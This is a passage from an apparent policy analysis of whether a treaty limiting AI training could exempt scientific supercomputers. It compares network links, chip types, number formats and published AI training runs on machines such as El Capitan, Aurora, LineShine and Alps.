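| 25 Gbit/s | 0.23 s | 4.1 days | 15.8 s | 305 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 3.9 s | 68 days | 323 s | 17 years |

The simulation spends as long waiting as computing when its links run at about 48 Gbit/s, and the training run does at about 107 Gbit/s. Nobody who paid for El Capitan's processors would accept having them wait half the time, so buyers of either kind of machine want several hundred Gbit/s per node. A minimum of 25 or 100 Gbit/s is well below that, and even 300 Gbit/s is below what the machines have.

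The arithmetic assumes that nodes stop computing while they wait for data, but good programs compute during some of the wait, which lowers the demand on the links. Other features of real simulations raise it. Halving the width of each node's block cuts its work to an eighth but its edge data only to a quarter, so spreading a fixed problem over more nodes requires faster links. The turbulence program also performs transposes, in which nodes trade slices of the whole grid with many others, and its developers had to reorganise the program to reduce them.

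### Other ways to measure a network

Simulation machines do not consistently have more network bandwidth for their computing speed than AI servers do, so drafters could not separate the two groups with a single minimum or maximum ratio. In FP16, El Capitan and JUPITER have about 200 Gbit/s per petaFLOP/s, AI servers have 320 to 400, Frontier has 522 and LineShine 3,300. A minimum that covered the AI servers would also cover Frontier and LineShine, and a maximum that covered them would also cover El Capitan and JUPITER. In FP64, the H100 server has about 6,000, with LineShine above it and Frontier, El Capitan and JUPITER below. A range set around the AI servers' ratios would separate some of today's machines, but an owner could move a machine out of that range by adding or removing cables.

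Latency, the delay before the first bit arrives, matters more to simulation than to training. Many simulations repeat machine-wide sums within each time step. Each message in a sum carries only eight bytes, but the nodes have to combine their numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Dongarra counts 22,680 nodes in LineShine, which makes 15 rounds. He gives the delay across a single hop as 1.07 microseconds, so a sum takes at least 16 microseconds, and a hundred sums in a time step would add 1.6 milliseconds. With a 100-microsecond delay, they would add 150 milliseconds, more than the 85 milliseconds the whole step took in the example.

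Such a delay would barely slow the training run. A ring of 100 nodes passes data on about 200 times per batch, so 100 microseconds each time adds 0.02 seconds to a 3.4-second step. A rule that covered only low-latency clusters would therefore favor the wrong operators, because a company could slow its network slightly to escape the rule and keep training, while a weapons laboratory could not slow its network and still do its work.

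The links inside a node or rack differ more. Singh, a technology commentator, compares LineShine's 1.6 terabits per second per node with NVLink 5, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, which carries 1.8 terabytes (14.4 terabits) per second per chip. A single NVIDIA chip therefore has nine times the bandwidth to its neighbours that a whole LineShine node has to the network. NVIDIA's largest current racks join 72 chips this way. El Capitan, Frontier and JUPITER join four accelerators per node and Aurora six, while LineShine has no accelerators.

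A rule that covered only clusters with eight or more directly linked chips would thus exempt all five scientific machines and still cover most commercial AI servers. This variant comes closest to what the laboratories would want. But it depends on how manufacturers currently package their chips, and the training example above ran on four-chip nodes. A government that wanted to escape inspection could order four-chip nodes, as JUPITER's owners did, and train models across them over the network.

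### What slow links do separate

Link speed is a better guide to machines whose parts hardly need to exchange data. The clearest case is volunteer computing, in which people lend a project their home computers. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, passed one exaFLOP/s this way in 2020. Each computer runs its own small simulation and returns the result. At 100 megabits per second, a home connection would need 53 minutes to send the 40 GB that a node in the training example sends for each batch. Research grids, which distribute independent jobs among university clusters over the academic internet, are similar, although a single cluster within a grid may have fast links.

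The executive order would have exempted volunteer computing networks for either of two reasons, their slow links or their being spread across many sites. The MIRI draft could cover them, because volunteers' graphics chips are "networked to perform workloads together" and a few hundred of them could exceed 16 H100-equivalents. A project over that limit would have to move its volunteers' computers into a declared facility. That would be absurd, so negotiators would probably have to remove or narrow the networking condition.

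Some data centres that only run finished models also manage with slow links. If a model fits in one server, that server can answer users without help from the others. A server that writes 10,000 tokens per second sends only about 40 kilobytes of text per second, which an old office network could carry. But Lockwood lists as a recent advance a method in which one group of chips reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer. The first group has to send its working data to the second for every request. Owners who use this method, or whose models are too big for one server, also want fast links. A cluster with slow links is therefore probably unsuited to ordinary training, but fast links are very weak evidence of what a cluster is for.

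### Slowing the links on purpose

Inspectors could also require slow links. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, or between chips and the data centre's network, so that owners could run existing models but not train new ones. This is sensible for a model that fits in one server. With 1 Gbit/s per node, the server could still easily send out its text, but the training run in the example would take 17 years instead of 66 days.

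The same limit would make the simulation impractical, stretching it from a day and a half to 68 days. Easing the limit would also speed up training. At 25 Gbit/s the simulation would still take almost three times as long as on El Capitan's own links, while the training run would finish within ten months. A government with 11,000 such nodes could use more than 100 of them and finish sooner, though with diminishing returns. No speed in the table keeps the simulation usable while putting the training run out of reach. Scher and colleagues would also allow limits on memory bandwidth, which would be worse for the laboratories because memory already holds back most simulations. A cap on links might suit a commercial data centre that serves chatbots, but it would make a scientific machine nearly useless.

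Training can also adapt to slow links in a way that simulation cannot. Each node can work through many batches alone and average only occasionally, instead of after every batch. If the nodes in the example averaged once per 100 batches, links of 25 Gbit/s would add 13 seconds to every 300 seconds of computing. Even at 1 Gbit/s, the run would take about four months instead of 17 years. However, the copies of the model drift apart between averages, so the same amount of arithmetic may produce a worse result. MIRI added its memory limit partly to stop people from training this way across small, scattered groups of chips.

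Simulations have no equivalent of these training methods, because the cells at the edge of a block depend on the neighbouring block after a single step. To compute 100 steps alone, a node would first need 200 layers of cells from each neighbour, which is as much data as exchanging two layers at every step. If the training methods improve, a rule that covers only clusters above a minimum link speed will miss more clusters that could carry out a forbidden run, and a cap on link speed will mostly slow down simulations.

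## Tests based on the type of chip

A rule could classify machines by their processors instead of their network. If it counted only "AI chips", a machine built from other processors would be exempt however fast it was. This would exempt a lot of ordinary equipment, because a data centre that hosts websites has no AI chips but may have enough processors to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Some scientific machines would also be exempt, depending on what counts as an AI chip.

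### Two definitions

Scher and colleagues define AI chips by purpose, as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The class includes GPUs and other accelerators, and may include hardware designed for something else if owners can effectively repurpose it. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex. Because the line is unclear, they rely on a cluster's capacity instead.

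The definition of an AI chip still matters in the draft by Scher and colleagues because it determines which factories inspectors monitor. Inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory to a declared cluster, and the United States and China could cap annual production. Members could trade other advanced chips freely among themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest two features for recognising today's AI chips. One is a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data much faster than ordinary memory. The other is specialised circuitry for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). These features easily distinguish AI chips from phone chips, but some supercomputer processors have them too.

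For their survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues started from an existing list of machine-learning hardware and applied four conditions to any chip not on it. The chip had to support a short number format such as FP16 or 8-bit integers (INT8), have dedicated matrix units, have HBM or similarly fast memory, and have been used to train a model on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

The training record condition makes sense in a survey of the past, where it excludes chips that look suitable only on paper, but it would be a mistake in a treaty. A newly designed chip has no record, so a government could fill a hall with such chips, and inspectors would have no authority over it until someone had trained a notable model there. The other three conditions describe hardware, so inspectors could check them from a data sheet or a sample chip.

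### LineShine's processors

LineShine has no accelerators. Export controls kept its builders from buying American GPUs, so they used a Chinese processor called the LX2, two to a node. The LX2 is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose kind of processor that runs an operating system, though an unusual one. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a paper on simulating materials with LineShine, says the LX2 has 304 cores, 32 GB of HBM, and support for FP64, FP32, FP16 and INT8. The chip's FP64 peak is 60.3 trillion operations per second, close to an H100's. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on the same machine, adds that every core has a vector unit and a matrix unit.

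A vector unit multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair. A matrix unit multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other and adds the products to a square grid, all in one instruction. An LX2 row holds eight FP64 numbers, so one matrix instruction does 64 multiplications where a vector instruction does eight. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) reports about a fourfold gain in peak speed.

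That paper uses the matrix units to simulate waves. *Matrix-PIC* (2026) uses them for particle-in-cell simulation, which follows charged particles through a grid of electric and magnetic fields. So matrix units are a sign that a chip is good at matrix arithmetic, which both AI and simulation need, but they are little evidence of how its owner intends to use it.

The LX2 therefore meets the three hardware conditions of Pilz and colleagues, and it may meet the fourth. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 11.5 billion weights that predicts the forces between atoms. The run used 12.4 million Armv9 cores on an exascale machine and reached 1.2 exaFLOP/s in FP32. Only LineShine fits that description of the machine. The same program reached 1.05 exaFLOP/s on a second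 machine with 45,000 GPUs. The LX2 meets the fourth condition if the people who keep the list count the model as "notable".

Under the MIRI definition, the LX2 is probably not a chip designed primarily for AI, but owners can clearly repurpose it for AI. At the speed that Zhou and colleagues reached, LineShine would perform 10^24 operations, enough to train a forbidden model, in under ten days. A rule that exempted machines without accelerators would therefore exempt LineShine.

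### What HPL-MxP measures

TOP500's mixed-format benchmark, HPL-MxP, gives some idea of how well a machine suits AI. It solves the same kind of problem as LINPACK but does most of the arithmetic in short formats, then corrects the answer in FP64. For example, if the fast arithmetic keeps only two digits, solving 3x = 1 gives x = 0.33. An exact check shows that 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01. Dividing this shortfall by 3 gives a correction of 0.0033, which brings the answer to 0.3333. Each round adds digits, and for a large system of equations the exact check takes far less computation than the original solution.

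Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) describe both tests on one machine in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*. In HPL, Aurora solved a system with 28.8 million unknowns in FP64 at 1.012 exaFLOP/s. For HPL-MxP, they stored the matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range and few digits, which takes a quarter of the memory FP64 does. They could therefore double the number of unknowns to 57.7 million, which requires eight times as much arithmetic, and Aurora reached 11.64 exaFLOP/s. By the standard operation count, the larger problem took about three hours and the smaller one more than four.

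The ratio between a machine's two scores is its speed-up. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives these figures:

| Machine | Processors | LINPACK (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs only | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| Frontier | CPUs and GPUs | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| El Capitan | CPU and GPU in one package | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | CPUs and GPUs | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

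LineShine's gain of 3.6 is close to the factor of four expected of a chip with no special circuitry for 16-bit formats. The efficiency Zhou and colleagues report is consistent with this, since it implies that the LX2's FP32 peak is twice its FP64 peak. The GPU machines gain much more because they have extra circuitry for low-precision numbers. The largest gain on the list is 24.4, achieved by CHIE-4, an AI cluster owned by the Japanese company SoftBank.

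The speed-up is a fair measure of how far a machine's designers favoured AI over simulation, but it doesn't reliably show how much AI work the machine can do, because weak FP64 performance raises the ratio just as strong FP16 performance does. LineShine has the lowest speed-up in the table but still reaches about 70 per cent of Frontier's speed on HPL-MxP. A treaty that exempted machines with a speed-up below five would exempt China's largest known supercomputer and cover the three American ones, so the United States would be unlikely to sign it.

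Software is a better reason to doubt that LineShine is very useful for AI. Pilz and colleagues warn that Chinese AI chips may not reach their theoretical speed because they lack software as mature as CUDA, which NVIDIA provides for its GPUs. But Zhou and colleagues got 24 per cent of the FP32 peak out of LineShine while training a model that makes poor use of matrix hardware. Better software would narrow the gap between actual and theoretical speed, and a treaty has to keep working after that happens.

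### Fugaku and El Capitan

Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, is a clearer example of a machine without AI chips. *At the Locus of Performance* (2022) describes its processor, the A64FX, as a 52-core CPU with HBM and vector units but no matrix units. Fugaku therefore does not meet the second condition of Pilz and colleagues. They compare it with Microsoft's Eagle, which has a similar LINPACK score but is almost seven times as fast in FP8.

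Although Fugaku is comparatively slow, it could still pass 10^24 operations in 55 days if training used a tenth of its FP16 peak, which *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives as 2.1 exaFLOP/s. The same paper describes a newer Chinese machine in the Sunway series, with 102,400 processors that each do 55 trillion FP16 operations per second, for a total of 2.7 times Fugaku's FP16 peak. Both machines run exactly four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, so any test based on the balance between the two would classify them as pure simulation machines, though both are far above the MIRI threshold.

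El Capitan raises a different problem because its processor, the MI300A, is both an AI chip and an ordinary processor. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes it as a single package with three pieces of silicon that hold CPU cores and six that work as a GPU. AMD, which makes the chip, lists 24 CPU cores, 228 GPU compute units and 128 GB of HBM. The CPU and GPU share this memory, so they can work on the same data without copying it.

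The MIRI draft recommends that governments avoid housing AI chips with other computer hardware, apart from supporting equipment, because a mixture could make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. Nobody can follow that advice with an MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU cores in one package. JUPITER's superchips also pair a CPU with a GPU. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is "not strictly necessary" and may be more trouble than inspecting a hall of mixed hardware. Inspectors could treat the CPU cores as supporting equipment, which would resolve the conflict with the draft's wording and bring the whole package under the rule.

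Whether a chip is "designed primarily for AI" would be harder to settle. AMD's data sheet presents the MI300A as a processor for "HPC and AI". HPC, or high-performance computing, is the industry's term for scientific and engineering work on large machines. The oil company Eni uses the same chip in its HPC7 system, the sixth-fastest on TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). A state could argue that the chip is primarily for science, and AMD's description would support it.

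### The decline of FP64 in AI chips

Drafters could instead look for chips that are good at FP64, which simulation needs and AI does not. However, chipmakers have begun to reduce FP64 capacity. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that NVIDIA replaced many of the FP64 units in Blackwell Ultra with units for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. The figures below, from Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*, give the speeds of three generations of NVIDIA chips in trillions of operations per second.

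| Generation | FP64, vector units | FP64, matrix units | FP32, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 34 | 67 | 67 |
| Blackwell | 40 | 150 (emulated) | 227 |
| Rubin | 33 | 200 (emulated) | 400 |

FP32 matrix speed has grown sixfold, while native FP64 speed is about the same as it was four years ago. Rubin does 33 trillion FP64 operations per second without emulation, little more than half as many as one of LineShine's CPUs. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* says that many customers who move to Blackwell will pay more for less FP64 performance, and that this is a good reason to look for used H100s.

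NVIDIA's answer is emulation, in which software builds FP64 results from shorter numbers. It works like long multiplication. A device that can only handle two-digit numbers can find 1,234 × 5,678 by multiplying 12 and 34 each by 56 and 78, then shifting the four results into place and adding them. An AI chip can do the small multiplications so quickly that emulation is still faster than its native FP64.

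AMD disputes how useful FP64 emulation is. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that the company said in November that the usual emulation methods suit fewer than 10 per cent of HPC workloads and triple the memory needed. AMD sells the rival product, so its percentage deserves some suspicion. Its basic point is sound, though, because emulation on matrix units only speeds up programs that multiply large matrices, and weather models mostly do other kinds of computation.

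AMD expects to release its rival chip, the MI430X, in 2027. It projects that the chip will perform 288 trillion FP64 operations per second in hardware, almost nine times Rubin's native figure. The US Department of Energy will use the MI430X in Discovery, Oak Ridge's next large machine, and two European systems will also use it.

Although the market is splitting, a legal exemption for scientific chips, for example those that do more than 100 trillion native FP64 operations per second, would have two problems. First, a chip with good FP64 can still be good at AI. AMD also projects 9.2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for the MI430X. If its speed falls in proportion to the length of the numbers, it would do about 2.3 quadrillion in FP16, more than twice as many as an H100. AMD advertises the chip for simulation and for "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a state runs for itself. A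 government could therefore buy exempt chips to train a model out of sight of inspectors.

Second, not all the laboratories buy chips with strong FP64. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had chosen Rubin for Mission, a machine for national security work. Rubin will also power the next flagship machines at Lawrence Berkeley in California and the Leibniz centre near Munich. A full rack of 144 Rubin GPUs does about 5 petaFLOP/s in native FP64 and more than 7 exaFLOP/s in what NVIDIA calls "AI for science". An FP64 test would therefore cover Mission, one of the machines whose owner has the most reason for secrecy, and exempt Discovery, which is for open research.

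Older scientific and AI machines are also hard to tell apart by their chips. JUPITER's superchips contain a Hopper-generation GPU, the same design as the H100s in Microsoft's Eagle, so any rule based on chip type has to treat the two machines alike. Even a test that worked today would work only until chipmakers changed their designs, which they do every year or two to suit their largest customers.

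### Restricting number formats

The MIRI draft includes a related idea that does not depend on sorting chips. Its technical body could limit the number formats that chips use "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". A scientific machine might, for example, run only FP64, or only FP32 and FP64. Classic simulations would run as before, but AI training would be slower without the shorter formats. This would suit the laboratories much better than slowing the links between nodes, which also hurts simulation.

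How much protection an FP64 restriction gives depends on the limit that inspectors want to enforce. A neural network can train in FP64, only more slowly, and Pilz and colleagues note that developers trained mainly in 32-bit formats until the late 2010s. On El Capitan, training in FP64 is about sixteen times slower. The table is based on the assumption that training runs at half of peak speed in either format.

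| Training run on El Capitan | In FP16 | In FP64 only |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit | 13 hours | 8 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, among the largest runs of 2025 | 9 months | 11 years |

An FP64-only rule would make a frontier-scale training run infeasible, but it would hardly hinder one at the MIRI limit. The rule could work well in a looser treaty that restricted only the largest models. Under the MIRI limits, inspectors would still have to monitor the machine.

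The rule would also interfere with more science than it used to, because some simulations have moved to shorter numbers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its forecast model in FP32 since 2021, and simulations of molecular motion commonly calculate most forces in FP32. A rule that allowed FP32 would not restrict these simulations. It would also hinder scientific AI less than chatbots. Zhou and colleagues write that their kind of model, unlike a language model, needs FP32 for accuracy. On Blackwell chips, moving from FP16 to FP32 would slow a language model's training about elevenfold.

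The conflict is sharper below 32 bits. Programs that solve equations the way HPL-MxP does do most of their work in 16-bit formats and would lose that advantage. Neural networks inside simulations, such as the one in the flame simulation, may use short formats for the same reason that chatbots do. Emulated FP64 would suffer most. According to a post in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*, NVIDIA's emulated version of LINPACK does its arithmetic on INT8 units. If inspectors switched those units off to prevent AI training, a rule meant to protect FP64 would reduce a Rubin machine such as Mission from 200 trillion FP64 operations per second per chip to 33 trillion on programs that benefit from emulation.

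Nobody has yet shown how to enforce such a limit on a machine whose owner wants to evade it. The FP16 circuits would still be in the chip, so the limit would have to be imposed by locking the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring, and they expect that inspectors on site or switched-off chips will be needed until the technology matures. A firmware lock would be hardest to trust on LineShine, because the chip's designers and the machine's owner answer to the same government.

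## How much AI work scientific machines do

Networks and processors don't distinguish scientific machines from AI clusters, so the argument for exempting scientific machines has to depend on their use for simulations. But scientists have also trained AI models on all five of the largest, and a language model trained on a smaller machine in Switzerland used almost seven times the computation that the MIRI draft would allow.

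### Runs before 2025

Researchers trained large models on supercomputers well before 2025, though often only to show that they could. In 2022 a Chinese team ran the training program BaGuaLu on 37 million cores of the newer Sunway machine. The program passed 10^18 operations per second with a model of 14.5 trillion weights. The team called it "brain-scale" because it could hold up to 174 trillion weights, roughly the number of connections in a human brain. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes work on Frontier with models of up to a trillion weights. *ORBIT* (2024) describes a climate model of 113 billion weights that trained at 1.6 exaFLOP/s on the same machine.

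Other teams finished language models, most of them small. In 2024 a Japanese group released a 13-billion-weight model trained on about 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes. *FinGPT* (2023) describes Finnish models trained on up to 768 accelerators of LUMI, a machine in Finland with the same accelerators as Frontier. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens on Summit. At six operations per weight per token, the Summit model took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and the Fugaku model about 3 × 10^22. Both training runs would have needed approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft, but neither came near its upper limit.

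### Runs since 2025

Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, did pass the limit. It was trained on Alps, which has 10,752 superchips of the type JUPITER uses. The main run used 2,048 to 4,096 of them for about three months. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate the run's total at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. At an even pace, Alps would have crossed 10^24 about two weeks into the run, using less than half of its chips.

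*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Intel, which makes Aurora's accelerators, trained language models on the machine. They used 1,536 chips to train a model with 6.9 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens. Each token passes through only 1.3 billion of those weights, so the run needed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. They stopped training a larger model, with 220 billion weights, after 100 billion tokens, because they only wanted to show that their software could handle it. In a separate speed test, training the larger model on 6,144 chips, a tenth of the machine, was about 90 per cent as efficient as on 192 chips.

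A weather model gives the best measure of what the whole of Aurora can do in training. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks trained on four decades of past weather to produce in seconds forecasts that take a simulation hours. A version with 40 billion weights ran on 60,480 chips at 10.21 exaFLOP/s, mostly in a 16-bit format. At that pace, a full training run would take about 15 hours and use 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Exempting "simulation" by name would be hard, because AERIS does the job of a weather simulation but is the same broad type of AI model as a chatbot. *ORBIT-2* (2025) raises the same difficulty. It describes climate models with up to 10 billion weights, run on Frontier, that sharpen rainfall maps from a 28-kilometre grid to a 7-kilometre one.

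The published runs on JUPITER are much smaller. In *Samples, Sources, Space*, Schiffer, Bode and colleagues (2026) trained 93 versions of a model that classifies regions of the human brain in microscope images, each on 64 to 256 chips. The runs took 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or about 10^21 each on average. A rule that added up a project's runs would have required approval for them, but a rule that counted each run separately would probably not have required it for any.

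On LineShine, Zhou and colleagues ran their model of 11.5 billion weights for only 1,000 steps, which took about 48 minutes. They fully trained only a version with 1.1 billion weights. Other users of the machine have published simulations at least as ambitious. *CerebroSim* describes a simulation of 100 trillion connections between brain cells, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* describes one of 100 million atoms.

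| Model | Machine | Chips | Weights (billions) | FLOP | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Alps | 2,048 to 4,096 | 70 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Finished |
| AERIS, largest test | Aurora | 60,480 | 40 | 5.5 × 10^23 | Projected from a speed test |
| Brain-image models | JUPITER | 64 to 256 per run | Under 1 | 9.4 × 10^22 in all | 93 finished runs |
| Intel's 7-billion model | Aurora | 1,536 | 6.9 | 3 × 10^22 | Finished |
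| Intel's 220-billion model | Aurora | 1,536 | 220 | 6 × 10^21 | Stopped early |
| Atomic-force model | LineShine | 40,960 | 11.5 | 3 × 10^21 | 1,000 steps |

The runs that filled a whole machine were short demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues wrote theirs up as a prize entry. These runs are good evidence of what Aurora and LineShine can do, but not of how people use them day to day.

### Weapons laboratories and public programmes

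El Capitan also trains AI models. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a joint project of the three US weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. They used federated training, in which each site trains a copy of a model on its own data and the sites combine the copies, so no site has to hand over its data. They first tried the method on unclassified scientific papers, using Meta's Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion weights. They then used it on classified machines, including El Capitan, to train models on proprietary data spread across the three laboratories. An exemption that assumed El Capitan only simulates weapons would therefore be wrong about how the machine is used.

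Commercial models run at the weapons laboratories too. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos machine, for scientists at all three laboratories. On a machine that does secret work, an inspector would have to distinguish running a finished model from training one.

US policy now favours this mixture. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It is meant to join the supercomputers and AI systems of all 17 national laboratories into one platform. Its aims include using AI for "the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile", and its listed collaborators include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis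 Mission’ Research Platform*.

The department's purchases show the same trend. Besides the AI clusters Solstice and Lux, it is buying Discovery and Doudna, the next flagship at Lawrence Berkeley. Both are successors to simulation machines, but the companies that make their chips also sell those chips for AI. Once the platform links such machines, a scientist may well simulate on one and train a model on another in the same project, and it will be hard to tell from a machine's name what work it does.

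In Europe, EuroHPC, the public body that co-owns JUPITER, LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo, runs a programme of AI Factories that offer computing time and help to companies and researchers who develop AI. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training data for models that carry out tasks on their own, received time on Leonardo through an AI Factories grant and time on JUPITER through a German AI competition. Since European governments hold competitions to award time on JUPITER for AI work, they could hardly refuse inspectors access on the grounds that the machine does no such work.

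### The share of machine time

Few figures exist for how much of a machine's time goes to AI. One is for Jean Zay, a French machine with a section of 1,456 H100s. Training Lucie 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, used 574,564 chip-hours there over about three months. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts this at roughly 5 per cent of the section's yearly budget. Apertus's main run used about 6 million chip-hours, a little over 6 per cent of the 94 million that 10,752 chips supply running all year.

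These are single projects, so the total for AI must be higher. During the Apertus runs, the Swiss centre gave its machine-learning platform about 1,500 of the 2,688 nodes with these chips, or 56 per cent. The JUPITER brain-image project, by contrast, used 316,000 chip-hours, equal to about 13 hours on the whole machine.

A machine that uses, say, nine-tenths of its time for simulation could still cross the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, so exempting such machines, as negotiators might want to, would fail. At the speed Apertus reached, 10^24 FLOP takes about 890,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of what the Swiss machine Alps can supply in a year. A laboratory could cross the limit and still report truthfully that 99 per cent of its machine's time went to science.

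### How fast a diverted machine would reach the limits

If a government used a whole scientific machine of 10,000 H100-equivalents to train one model, and the machine ran at half its peak speed, it would sustain 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 202,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.

Alps is almost exactly such a machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives its speed in the 16-bit format BF16 as 10.6 exaFLOP/s, or about 10,800 H100-equivalents. Half of peak looks optimistic, because training Apertus on Alps took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in 6 million chip-hours, or 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 32 per cent of peak. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 trillion FLOP/s per chip for most models on JUPITER and its prototype, or 32 to 40 per cent of peak. AERIS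 reached 38 per cent on Aurora.

| Machine and assumed speed | exaFLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, half of peak | 4.9 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, Apertus's speed per chip | 3.1 | 53 minutes | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| LineShine, average over the run by Zhou and colleagues | 1.03 | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 3 years |
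| Aurora, speed of AERIS | 10.2 | 16 minutes | 27 hours | 113 days |
| El Capitan, half of peak | 22 | 8 minutes | 13 hours | 52 days |

The lower utilisation makes little difference at the MIRI limit. Every machine in the table passes that limit in less than two weeks, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole run.

A run of 10^24 FLOP is small by the standards of AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both models date from 2025. A machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine days to match DeepSeek-R1, twelve days to match gpt-oss-120B, and more than three years to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was among the largest runs of that year.

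The leading companies do not publish how much computation they use to train their current models, but the size of their sites indicates what is possible. A site with a million H100-equivalents, running at half its peak speed for three months, performs about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000-chip machine would need 25 years to match that, and El Capitan would need between five and six years.

### Why a laboratory is a poor place to train a leading model

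The main obstacle is that these machines are too small, and this becomes a bigger problem each year as the public share of AI capacity falls. A state that wanted to compete with the leading companies would do better to build an AI cluster, or take one over, than to divert its weapons computer. Other obstacles would also delay a determined government, some for longer than others.

Ordinary users of a scientific machine wait in a queue and get a limited number of nodes for a limited time. Hatanpää and colleagues had to cut the number of stages in their weather model to fit LUMI's standard queue, which had a limit of 1,024 nodes. A long training run has to be saved, stopped and queued again when its time runs out. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem by spreading one training run over LUMI, Frontier and the Dutch machine Snellius, and taking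 the queues into account when placing work. The experiments didn't need administrator rights on any of the three machines. The model had only 0.6 billion weights, but inspectors in any one country would have seen only part of the run.

Job queues limit a machine's users far more than its owners. For Apertus, the Swiss centre created a separate queue for large jobs, raised its time limit to 48 hours and kept spare nodes ready in case of failures. According to Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, it can also move nodes from one scientific community to another by changing labels in its management software, and it did so to meet the release deadline. Training also suits these centres better than other AI work does. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) points out that they exist to run single enormous jobs, whereas offering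 a finished model to the public requires services that run continuously, which fit badly with a queue. Large training runs, the AI work that suits scientific machines best, are also what cluster thresholds are meant to catch.

Software causes more trouble, and Coles and colleagues describe months of it. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and the training speed swung from run to run. Heavy network traffic held up control messages. Nodes crashed because of an operating system fault that programmers had fixed in 2022, but not in the version the centre had tested for Alps. The team finally reached 723 tokens per second on each of 4,096 chips. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 59 days, though Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic once overheads are included.

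Older chips can also lack features that training needs. Summit's chips did not support BF16, so the RedPajama team had to use FP16, which handles very small numbers less well, and make smaller adjustments to the weights, which may have hurt the result. On LineShine, Zhou and colleagues needed about 24 minutes to start the program and its communication software, and they had to write their own replacement for functions that GPU software usually provides. They also tuned the code, which cut the time for a training step from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. Such problems delay the first team on a machine much more than the second, because fixes can be shared. The network fix from Alps, for example, is now in a public software library.

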